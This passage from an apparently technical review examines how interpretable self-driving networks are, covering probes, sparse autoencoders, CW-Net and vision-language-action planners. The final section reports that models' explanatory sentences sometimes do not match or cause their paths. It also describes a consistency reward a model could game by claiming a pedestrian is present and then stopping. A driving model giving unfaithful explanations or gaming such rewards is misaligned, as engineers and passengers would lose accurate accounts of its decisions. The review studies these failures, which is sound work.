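The two-layer network does surprisingly well with the box alone. A likely reason is that it uses the same position cue as MonoDepth, Z = f · Y / y, where y is how far below the horizon a vehicle touches the road. A linear probe can't divide by y, but a small network can learn to approximate the division. Using the query still halves the remaining error, so the query must contain more information about distance than the box does.

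On real KITTI images, distance estimates from the two-layer probe on DETR's queries were off by 1.03 m on average, compared with 0.64 m for MonoDETR, a network trained on 3D boxes. The median object in this test was 25.3 m away.

DETR does not output distances and was not trained to estimate them, yet a probe can read distance from its queries to within about a metre. DETR might use this information, perhaps to separate overlapping cars, or distance might follow from other things it needs to represent. Kim and colleagues did not alter the distance information to see whether the 2D boxes changed. They describe the result as 3D understanding, which is a stronger claim than a probe can support.

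### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only properties that a researcher thought to ask about. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for recurring parts of the features without any labels. Its purpose is to undo superposition, in which a network stores more properties than it has numbers by giving each property a direction of its own. Two numbers can hold three properties if the directions are 120° apart:

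pedestrian = (1, 0)

traffic cone = (−0.5, 0.87)

wet road = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number now changes with all three properties, so no single name fits it. The network can still detect each property by multiplying the features by that property's direction, adding up the products and ignoring negative sums. If only the pedestrian is present, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the pedestrian is detected. If a traffic cone is also present, the features add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both objects are still detectable, but at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when few of the properties occur together.

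An SAE tries to recover such directions from many recorded examples. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, write the calculation for a list of features x as

z = W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc

a = the k largest values in z, with all other values and any negative ones set to zero

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder weights W_enc compute a score for every unit in the dictionary, and only the k units with the highest scores stay active. Each unit has a fixed direction, a column of W_dec, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the active units. Training reduces the error ‖x − x̂‖². Another version keeps all positive scores and penalizes large ones. In the example above, an ideal SAE would have three units and rewrite (1, 0) as the pedestrian unit at strength 1.

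The units have no names, so researchers usually look at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and describe what those inputs have in common. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes a unit's meaning depend on a set of examples and on the human categories someone compares it with. In their illustration, three units respond to tigers, but one also responds to cars. Someone looking for units that respond to tigers would find this one, but someone who started with the unit and looked at what activates it would give it a different meaning.

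An SAE unit can also be easy to name yet fail to respond to many inputs that fit the name. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated each unit. Of 1,347 units that scored as highly readable, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts. The study covered only language models, but if the same happened in a detector, a unit that seemed to represent pedestrians might fail to respond to many of them.

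*Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, December 2025) applied the first SAE for 3D data to Dora-VAE, a network that compresses the shape of a single object into 4,096 short lists of numbers and then reconstructs it. The SAE had 512 units, with eight active per list on average. The researchers tested it on about 53,000 objects such as those used in animation and design.

Most of the units marked places. A unit was typically active in one or more stripes across the object and inactive elsewhere. To test whether Dora-VAE used these units, Miao and colleagues subtracted them from its features:

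z′ = z − t · aⱼ · wⱼ

Here z is one of the short lists, aⱼ is the strength of unit j, wⱼ is its direction, and t runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete removal). Gradually removing a unit for one end of an object made parts of the shape vanish there and appear elsewhere instead of sliding across. Replacing one unit with another for a different region moved the parts there without changing their form.

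These edits are good evidence that the reconstruction depends on the units. But Dora-VAE involves no streets, classes or detections, and its units mostly describe location. Engineers can already read location from a driving network's BEV grid, but they need to know what the features in each cell mean.

### Removing units from a planner

All three driving studies with SAEs examined networks that choose a path. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) studied two such planners, GTRS and iPad. Both predict a score for each of many candidate paths and choose the best. GTRS predicts each part of the score with a separate head, for example one for collisions and one for traffic lights.

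They placed the SAE directly before the scoring step, so that every candidate path has its own set of active units. Their preferred version had 256 units, of which 64 were active at a time. They then used circuit analysis, which looks for the small set of internal connections behind a particular behaviour. A quick first pass estimates how much unit i affects head h:

estimate = (∂f_h / ∂aᵢ) · (aᵢ − average of aᵢ)

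For the most promising units, a slower pass sets each one to its average and measures the real change in the head's output:

effect = average of |f_h(a) − f_h(a with aᵢ set to its average)|

The connections with large effects form the circuit. In GTRS, a group of units that responded to a car ahead affected every scoring head, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the network learned to associate a car close ahead with a red light, because cars often stop close together at red lights. This would be a shortcut, and an ordinary score for traffic-light compliance wouldn't reveal it. The circuit is good evidence that these units influence the traffic-light head. The evidence for the label "car ahead" is weaker, because the label comes from inspecting the scenes that activate the units most.

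In iPad, the planner apparently did not use the rear camera. Removing that camera's image left the units' activity unchanged, and the prediction had no measurable gradient with respect to the image.

In the main experiment, Motzkus and Bernhard removed three units from GTRS. They chose the first because it lowered several predicted scores, and the other two because both correlated closely with it and also influenced several heads. The table shows results from NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates planned paths in recorded traffic. Higher values are better in every row.

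| Measure | SAE inserted | Three units removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

GTRS scored 0.524 without an SAE, so the edited planner was also better than the original. The planner evidently used these three units, because removing them consistently shifted its choice of path toward more cautious driving, with less progress and fewer violations.

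It is less clear that the improvement came from finding a specific fault. The study reports no test of removing three random units, which might also have made the planner more cautious. Passing the features through a different SAE, with 1,024 units and none removed, gave a score of 0.552, which was higher than the original planner's. The three units were chosen for their effect on the scores and have no established meaning, so the experiment improved the driving without explaining why in human terms.

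Inserting the preferred SAE lowered the score from 0.524 to 0.496, although the SAE reproduced 99.5% of the variance in the features. The missing 0.5% can matter. In the earlier example with principal component analysis, the feature that separated pedestrians from posts accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, so an SAE could lose that feature completely and still reproduce 99.5% of it.

### Route, past motion and the image

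A planner also has information that most detectors lack, such as the intended route and the car's recent movements, which can help predict the car's path without any view of the street. A car that has driven straight at a steady speed for four seconds will usually go on doing so. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas et al., 2026) cites two earlier studies in which past motion alone was enough for high scores on tests that compare a planned path with the recorded one. A planner trained with these inputs may learn to make little use of the image.

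The planner built to examine this uses one front camera and a single query of 384 numbers. The query starts from the route intent (straight, left or right) and four seconds of past motion, then collects image features in four rounds. The network turns the final query into 50 candidate paths. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) reads the query after the last round and has 384 units, of which 24 are active at a time. Because the SAE has only as many units as the query has numbers, it can't give every property its own unit if the planner stores more than 384 properties.

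Gagvani and colleagues grouped units that tended to be active in the same scenes, without using labels, and obtained four groups. They assigned each scene to its most active group and each group to its most common route intent. This recovered the intent with 98.3% accuracy.

The 98.3% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the planner receives the route intent as an input. The grouping showed that this input was still prominent in the query after four rounds. Most scenes were also the easiest kind, driving straight. Accuracy was 99.8% for driving straight, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns, so an average of 98.3% means that between 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight. Always answering "straight" would therefore have scored at least 78%. The groups did capture something beyond the route, since one of the two groups for driving straight was most active at low speeds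 and the other at high speeds.

A second experiment measured how much the image mattered. Gagvani and colleagues combined each of 9,000 images with three route intents and two past motions, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving at about 6 m/s. They then divided the variance in the units' activity among the inputs:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route intent | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
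| Intent and past motion together | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image together with intent, past motion or both | 18.5% |

The last row covers interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a red light might change a unit strongly when the car is moving but hardly at all when it has stopped. The image therefore contributes to about a third of the variance, and the other two thirds depend only on the route and past motion.

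These shares don't measure how much each input influenced the planned path. A unit that varies little can still determine whether the car brakes, and a large variation may have no effect on the path. The shares also depend on the test inputs. Comparing a stopped car with a moving one gives past motion a larger share than comparing two similar speeds would.

To see whether particular units responded to the scene, Gagvani and colleagues used an image generator to edit the camera images, for example by turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, while keeping the route and past motion the same. In one example, turning the light red strongly changed the activations of a few units, and the planned path became a full stop.

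They also increased units by hand and measured how much the planner braked. If a unit rises when a red light appears, increasing it directly should make the car brake. Among the most responsive units, the direction of the effect matched in 61% of cases, compared with about half by chance. The correlation between the two effects was 0.172, so a unit's response to the edit accounted for only about 3% of the differences in braking. Some units controlled braking reliably, but for most, knowing what they responded to in the image was little help in predicting how they would affect the planner.

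### Blocks of directions in driving world models

A driving world model predicts how a street scene will develop and uses the same network to choose the car's actions. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, examined three layers in each of three such models, DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM. Besides ordinary SAEs, they tested block dictionaries, in which one unit consists of several directions:

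SAE unit: a · d

block of four: a₁ · d₁ + a₂ · d₂ + a₃ · d₃ + a₄ · d₄

An SAE unit can only become stronger or weaker, while a block can also change its mix of directions, so a single block could represent cars seen from behind and from the side. The spatial version that Tao and colleagues proposed also lets a block contribute to neighbouring places in the image and corrects its first reconstruction once.

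They compared the units with scene-graph labels for 300 camera images. A scene graph lists the objects in a picture and the relations between them, such as one car being ahead of another in the same lane. Eleven tasks tested whether single units could locate cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights, and whether linear probes could read relations and states from the reconstructed features. The table gives averages over all nine layers. A reconstruction score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

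| Dictionary | Reconstruction | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.680 | 0.540 |
| Nested SAE | 0.668 | 0.567 |
| Basic block dictionary | 0.751 | 0.577 |
| Spatial block dictionary | 0.755 | 0.589 |

The nested SAE, which has to reconstruct the features at several dictionary sizes, reconstructs slightly worse than the ordinary one but agrees better with the labels, so good reconstruction does not guarantee readable units. The comparison also favours the blocks, because every method selects 64 units for each place in the picture and a block contains four numbers, which gives the blocks 256 numbers to the SAE's 64.

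Even the best blocks match familiar categories only loosely. For spatial dictionaries trained on a smaller set of 800 scenes, the best block's F1 score was 0.65 for roads, 0.32 for cars and 0.05 for traffic lights. The probes did better on some of the relations and could tell whether one car was to the left of another with 95% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers chose the categories, and software produced the labels from map data and trained perception models, including the camera-based 3D detector FCOS3D. People reviewed some of the graphs before release, but the evaluation used the automatically generated ones. A low score can therefore mean that a unit represents something outside the chosen categories, or that the labels are wrong. Tao and colleagues state that their score measures agreement with the labels, not causal relevance.

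### Sixteen simulated crashes

Tao and colleagues tested whether the blocks affected driving in 16 cases, from 13 scenes, where the path planned by SimWAM or a version of DriveLaW led to a collision in simulation. They used the labels to shortlist blocks that located cars or roads, then searched for edits that prevented the crash. In one of the two SimWAM cases they describe in detail, adding a direction within a car-related block slowed the approach to a box truck. In the other, removing a road-related block slowed the car and changed its path around a delivery truck. Both edits prevented the collision in three runs with different random noise, and the edited paths passed checks for comfort and staying on the road.

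In the run used to choose the edits, the edits removed the at-fault collision in 15 of the 16 cases, and 10 also passed every driving check. Over three runs, the edits removed the collision every time in 11 cases, and only six passed every check each time. All 13 scenes came from the data used to fit the dictionaries, and the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

The edits were also enormous. Tao and colleagues report their size as

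edit size = ‖change in the features‖ / ‖original features‖

which was 10.34 for the box truck and 2.54 for the delivery truck. In the box-truck case, the change was ten times as large as everything the features had contained. SimWAM had probably never processed features like these, so its response may reveal little about how it normally treats a truck.

The removal is also so large that it may create feature values that never occur in normal driving. Removing one part of a sum can change it by 2.54 times the sum's original size only if the parts partly cancel each other. For example, if one block contributes 5 to a feature and another contributes −4, the total is 1, and removing the first block leaves −4. If −4 never occurs in normal driving, the removal has introduced an unfamiliar value as well as taking away the block's contribution.

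Tao and colleagues suggest that, in the box truck case, information about vehicles had too little influence on the timing of SimWAM's approach. This fits the block's usual activity, which was stronger when vehicles covered more of the lane ahead. But they computed the added direction from its effect on the planned path, in a way that favoured slowing down, and it also worked when they applied it away from the truck. The edit may therefore simply have made the car slow down.

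The controls used random changes. Three random directions within the car-related block all failed to prevent the collision. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if a third of all random directions prevented it, three chosen at random would all fail about 30% of the time. For the road-related block, one of three random rotations of the removed contribution prevented the collision.

### From planners to detectors

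None of these SAE studies examined a leading detector or occupancy network. In a table comparing published code and data for this kind of research on driving networks, Tao and colleagues list four studies: the three above and one on models that combine vision, language and driving actions. The closest work on perception is the probing of UniAD's grid and of 2D detectors, but neither tested whether the networks use the information the probes found.

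The results for planners don't carry over directly to detectors. The features of Gagvani and colleagues' planner mostly represent route and past motion, while the features of a detector that receives only sensor data would have to represent other things. A detector's output would also be easier to test in one respect, because an engineer can check whether one box disappears while the others stay in place, whereas a planner can avoid a collision for many reasons, including general caution.

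Readable units can also come from the data instead of the network's training. Tao and colleagues cite a finding by Heap and colleagues that automated interpretability measures don't distinguish trained transformers from random ones. An untrained layer multiplies its input by random weights, but similar patches of an image still produce similar features. An SAE could therefore devote a unit to red lights even if the network had learned nothing about them. Applying the same SAE method to an untrained copy of the planner would show how many readable units appear without training. Neither Motzkus and Bernhard nor Gagvani and colleagues report this comparison.

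Researchers who use SAEs can answer the objection that a decodable property might be unused, because interventions test use directly. If removing a unit changes the path, the planner depended on it, regardless of how the unit was named. This test works even when the reconstruction is poor. Tao and colleagues added only the change in the chosen block to the original features, so the part their dictionary couldn't reconstruct stayed in place. Motzkus and Bernhard instead ran the planner on the reconstruction, so all their results include the SAE's errors.

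The results of an intervention apply only to the edits and scenes tested. Almost any large change to a planner's features will alter its path, so a convincing test needs to compare the edit with random changes of the same size and should keep the features within their normal range. An intervention also doesn't confirm that a unit's label is correct. Removing a "pedestrian" unit might delete the box around a pedestrian because the unit actually represented upright objects, in which case removing it might also delete the box around a post. Testing the removal on both pedestrians and posts would help to distinguish the two meanings.

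An edit that has no effect is just as hard to interpret. If the detector still outputs the box after a unit for the legs is removed, it may ignore legs, or the upper body may have been enough by itself.

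## Systems that report concepts, intermediate maps or sentences

Some developers design systems to produce readable outputs, rather than naming a trained network's internal units afterwards. These outputs can be a map of detected objects, a list of concepts or a sentence about why the car is slowing down. Developers mostly use them to explain why the planner chose a path, without explaining the detections it received.

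### Boxes and occupancy maps on a screen

*Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (Heaven, 2020) describes a "pacifier" screen that Uber showed to anxious passengers in a self-driving car. The screen showed hazards in orange and red and safe areas in blue. If the car slows near the kerb while the screen shows a pedestrian there, passengers will naturally assume the pedestrian is the reason.

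Developers have a good case for readable displays. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, written for the self-driving company Motional, Tomov (2026) describes a car that brakes suddenly on a clear road. The people inside can't tell whether it detected a hazard they missed or malfunctioned. Boxes on a screen would help locate the fault. A box around empty space points to the perception model, while correct boxes and a needless stop point to the planner. The log from the Tempe crash helped investigators in this way.

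Whether the boxes explain the planner's choice depends on how the two are connected. There are two basic designs:

path = P(boxes)

path = P(features), with boxes = D(features)

If the planner learns about a person at the kerb only through the detector's boxes, an engineer can delete that person's box, rerun the planner and see whether the path changes. In many end-to-end networks, however, the planner works directly from internal features, and the boxes are a separate output. Deleting a box then leaves the path unchanged, even if the planner used information about the person. Gagvani and colleagues point out that additional outputs such as occupancy maps help to show what the features contain but don't identify which features the planner uses. The detection head is like a large probe in this respect. Motzkus and Bernhard add that end-to-end designs remove the clear interfaces at which engineers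 used to test each module separately.

A planner of the first kind can also ignore a box it receives, as happened in one of Motional's tests, described below. Neither design shows why the perception model put a pedestrian at the kerb. Heaven warns that more transparent networks can lead people to trust them too much, and a tidy picture of the street could have the same effect.

### Concept bottlenecks and prototypes

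A concept bottleneck makes the network base its decision on a list of named properties. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, credits the idea to Koh and colleagues. The network first computes the concepts c from the input x, then the output y from the concepts alone:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

Suppose a detector scored pedestrians as 2 × "upright" + 3 × "has legs", and gave the person at the kerb 0.9 for the first concept and 0.2 for the second. The score would be 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4, so an engineer could see that most of it came from "upright".

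This is an advantage over a probe, because the output depends on the input only through the concepts. But g is still an ordinary network, and it could compute "has legs" from the metal post. The concept values can also carry information beyond what their names describe. If g gave "upright" a value of 0.90 for people near posts and 0.95 for people in the open, f could use the difference, although a human reader would see both values as confident.

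Prototype networks compare parts of the input with learned examples. In the survey's illustration, a network recognises a bird partly because its head matches the head of a prototypical bird. A detector could similarly match a cluster of laser points to a stored cluster from a pedestrian's legs. An engineer could see from the match which example mattered, but not whether the clusters were similar in height, width or number of points.

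These systems can be nearly as accurate as conventional ones. According to the survey, a prototype network for images came close to some of the best conventional models. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) uses a bottleneck of 643 values to predict a car's steering angle and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and reports errors competitive with those of black-box networks. However, its steering error was 2.7 times as large on nuScenes as on the Comma dataset, and its distance error was 4.3 times as large. Some of the conventional networks failed to learn the nuScenes task at all, so doing better than them on that dataset isn't strong evidence that the bottleneck preserves accuracy.

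A list of concepts may also leave out something the task requires. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) combines labelled concepts, such as "Traffic light is green" and "Obstacle: person", with unlabelled ones. The unlabelled concepts can represent what the list lacks, but someone then has to work out what they mean, as with the units of a sparse autoencoder.

Nobody seems to have published a concept bottleneck or a prototype network that outputs 3D boxes for driving. *ProtoP-OD* (2024) applies prototypical parts to object detection, apparently in ordinary images. *Interpretable Affordance Detection on 3D Point Clouds with Probabilistic Prototypes* (2025) works with 3D points, but it divides objects into parts according to how people can use them, such as a handle for grasping. A 3D detector would be harder to build this way. Yes-or-no concepts could support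 classifying an object as a pedestrian, but they can't place a box to within a few centimetres, so a separate part of the network would have to predict the geometry. People would also have to label properties such as visible legs for many thousands of objects.

### How CW-Net works

Researchers at MIT and Motional added a concept bottleneck to an already trained planner. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, CW-Net (concept-wrapper network). Nature published the study in September 2026.

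The original planner learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. Its input is a list of the objects, road layout and route, which the perception system and map have already put into symbolic form. It works in four steps:

1. One part of the network summarises the scene as a list of numbers h.
2. Another proposes k candidate paths τ₁ to τₖ.
3. An encoder combines the scene with each path, giving the features zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ).
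4. A reward layer estimates how human-like each path is, rᵢ = R(zᵢ), and the planner chooses the path with the highest reward.

CW-Net replaces only the reward layer. A concept classifier C now turns the features into values for concepts such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" and "Close to cyclist", and a new reward layer R′ uses only these values:

r′ᵢ = R′(C(zᵢ))

The rest of the planner stays frozen. The classifier trains on scenes with labelled concepts, and the new reward layer trains to choose the same paths as the original planner. On nuPlan, a benchmark with simulated driving, the two planners differed by less than 1% on every measure.

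Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the rewards depend only on the concept values. The explanations are therefore faithful to the values, but the concept names may not describe those values correctly. In the 2024 tests, the classifier averaged 54% accuracy, 77% recall and only 23% precision, so about three in four of its positive answers were wrong. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* says that the published version used a dataset of 130 million labelled scenes, which lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the published validation results still contain classification errors.

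A second difficulty is that the concept labels name types of scene, but every candidate path starts in the same scene. Under the formula, two paths with the same concept values get the same reward, so the planner can rank one above the other only if their values differ. Suppose "Approaching stopped vehicle" is 0.70 for a path that stops and 0.62 for one that continues, and a higher value increases the reward. The dashboard displays the chosen path's value, 70%, but the choice depended on the eight-point difference, which the concept's name doesn't explain.

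CW-Net also explains only the planner's decisions, not the detections the planner receives. A high value for "Approaching stopped vehicle" doesn't show why the perception model put a box around a vehicle, or even whether it did. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit within the planner. CW-Net can link a stop to training scenes with stopped vehicles, but can't explain why the planner treated the current scene as similar to them.

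### Track tests and user studies

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net in a real car on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver. In the first of three situations, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pickup zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the value for the concept "Close to another vehicle" was high. When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the value fell and the car began to drive. This test used a variant of the network, so the argument for faithfulness may not fully apply to it.

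In the second, the car always stopped next to a traffic cone, and "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop although no vehicle was there. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped at the same place, so the cone was not a necessary cause. The concept values over time differed by only 1.12 between the two runs, compared with an average of more than 200 between random events. Setting the concept's value to zero and letting the reward layer choose again would test the concept itself more directly, and CW-Net's design makes this easy.

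In the third situation, the most instructive for perception, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the person. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car. A screen showing a correct box around the cyclist would have falsely reassured the driver.

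The low concept value was a useful warning, but it couldn't show what caused it. Kenny and colleagues also suggest that the concept may have been weak because too few training scenes included cyclists or because the training loss was unsuitable. Either problem could have produced the same low value in a planner that did respond to cyclists.

Kenny and colleagues tested whether the explanations help other people by recreating the three situations online for 120 participants. One group got the CW-Net explanation and the other a generic one, and both rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken first guess. Agreement averaged 3.37 with the CW-Net explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a large difference. But the researchers had chosen situations in which the first guess was wrong and the concept pointed to a better answer, so the result doesn't show how people would respond when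 the concept is wrong, which the classifier's low precision suggests could happen often.

The Nature version includes broader studies. The Rundown reports that one had nine Motional experts and 30 other people. Another, with 99 participants in its analysis, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. It used recordings that Motional had collected on public roads in Las Vegas while a person was driving. Participants predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events. Such predictions are a more useful measure than agreement with a wrong guess, though nobody has shown that CW-Net prevents crashes. The project's page, as quoted by The Rundown, describes CW-Net as a proof of concept with one type of planner and says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

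### Sentences about the drive

Other systems describe the scene or the decision in words. DriveLM pairs nuScenes scenes with linked questions and answers about what is there, what will happen and what the car should do. Hint-AD adds a pretrained vision-language model to an existing end-to-end driving network and trains it to produce captions for objects in 3D and explanations of the drive that align with the network's internal features. Hint-AD comes closest to putting a perception model's features into words, but a caption can match the features without identifying the evidence that led the model to predict a box.

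Newer vision-language-action models generate text before they output a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 generates a single sentence linking a cause to a manoeuvre, such as slowing down for a pedestrian. The sentence assumes the pedestrian is there, without giving a reason for the detection. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, warns that the text may explain the action after the fact instead of determining it.

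These models compute the path from both the text and the images, so the path can bypass the sentence. In CW-Net, by contrast, the reward layer has access only to the concepts. *VLADriveBench* (2026) traces the connections in two designs. The Alpamayo models have a separate path decoder that attends to image features and to the stored features of the sentence. ORION, another driving model, answers three rounds of questions, which a further component compresses into a single planning token.

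Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the sentence matters by changing it while keeping the images the same. "Nudge left" could become "Nudge right", for example. Any new wording might disturb a model a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect = distance(path after edit, original path) − distance(path after paraphrase, original path)

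The distance is the average gap between corresponding points on the two paths. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the change when the cameras go blank. ORION's results come from DriveLM scenes, and the others come from an NVIDIA dataset.

| Change to the text | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 25.9 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| Replaced with meaningless filler | 17.1 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
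| Decision copied from another scene | 4.3 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| Decision negated | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 18.3 |
| Decision rewritten as a different one | 10.1 | −0.7 | 14.9 | 19.5 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to a changed decision, so their paths depend on the presence of text but only weakly on its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern and clearly uses the meaning. Manalu and colleagues say the two Alpamayo models differ only in their final training, but according to *VLADriveBench* the newer one also has a stronger backbone and more training data, so any of these could explain the difference.

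The percentages need careful interpretation, partly because blanking the cameras is an extreme change that makes most other effects look small. A good driver who can see a pedestrian should also ignore a false note that the road is clear, so a small effect may partly reflect sensible reliance on the cameras. In principle, a sentence could correctly describe the reason for a path without having caused the path.

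A simpler check is whether the unedited sentence matches the path. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which the text announced a move to the left or right and checked on which side the path ended:

| Model and dataset | Scenes with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA | 71 of 155 | 46% |

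The Alpamayo models did no better than chance on this check. This seems to conflict with the first experiment, where Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to changes in meaning. One possible explanation is that the check understates how well the sentences fit the path. Several of Alpamayo-1.5's sentences describe small nudges around an obstacle, and on a road that bends left, a car that nudges right still ends up on the left. AutoVLA's sentences, by contrast, match the path but have little influence on it. The model also receives a driving instruction, and both the sentence and the path could follow from that.

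The researchers also erased the object named in each sentence from the camera images, including its shadow and reflections, and had the models write a new sentence. The new sentences never described the erased object as present, so they do depend on the images, as a good caption would. But the path sometimes didn't follow the new sentence. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's sentence changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left for another vehicle, while its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

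Tests in the CARLA simulator broadly agree on which models use their text. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), *VLADriveBench* found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning influences its actions, while ORION's is a by-product. *VLADriveBench* itself treats its effect sizes for the Alpamayo models as upper bounds. These models were trained on real video, so the simulated images probably weakened their vision and increased the text's influence.

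*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify what matters in a scene. When a car drives on at a green light, for example, the light is a cause, a pedestrian waiting nearby could change what the car does by stepping out, and a van parked on the shoulder has no effect. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such differences. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points below general-purpose models with the same language backbone.

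Chembu and colleagues also compared the models' paths with 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes, for instance with the light red instead of green. The models' scores on the questions didn't correlate with the accuracy of their paths. Good answers may therefore be poor evidence of good driving decisions. But with so few models, a moderate correlation would be hard to detect, and the reference paths are synthetic. The benchmark also tests knowledge of the street without checking whether a model's sentence matches its computation.

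Developers can train a model to make its text and path agree. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward that is positive when the text makes the model more confident in its own path than the camera images alone do. A second version compares the text with text that implies a different manoeuvre. Both encourage the model to use what it writes, but neither checks whether the text matches the scene. A model could earn the reward by writing that a pedestrian is ahead and then stopping, even if no pedestrian is there.

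Long explanations are also slow to produce. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* describes work that moves the reasoning into a model's hidden features so that it can run in real time. Engineers would then have to study those features directly, because they would have no sentence to edit or compare with the path.
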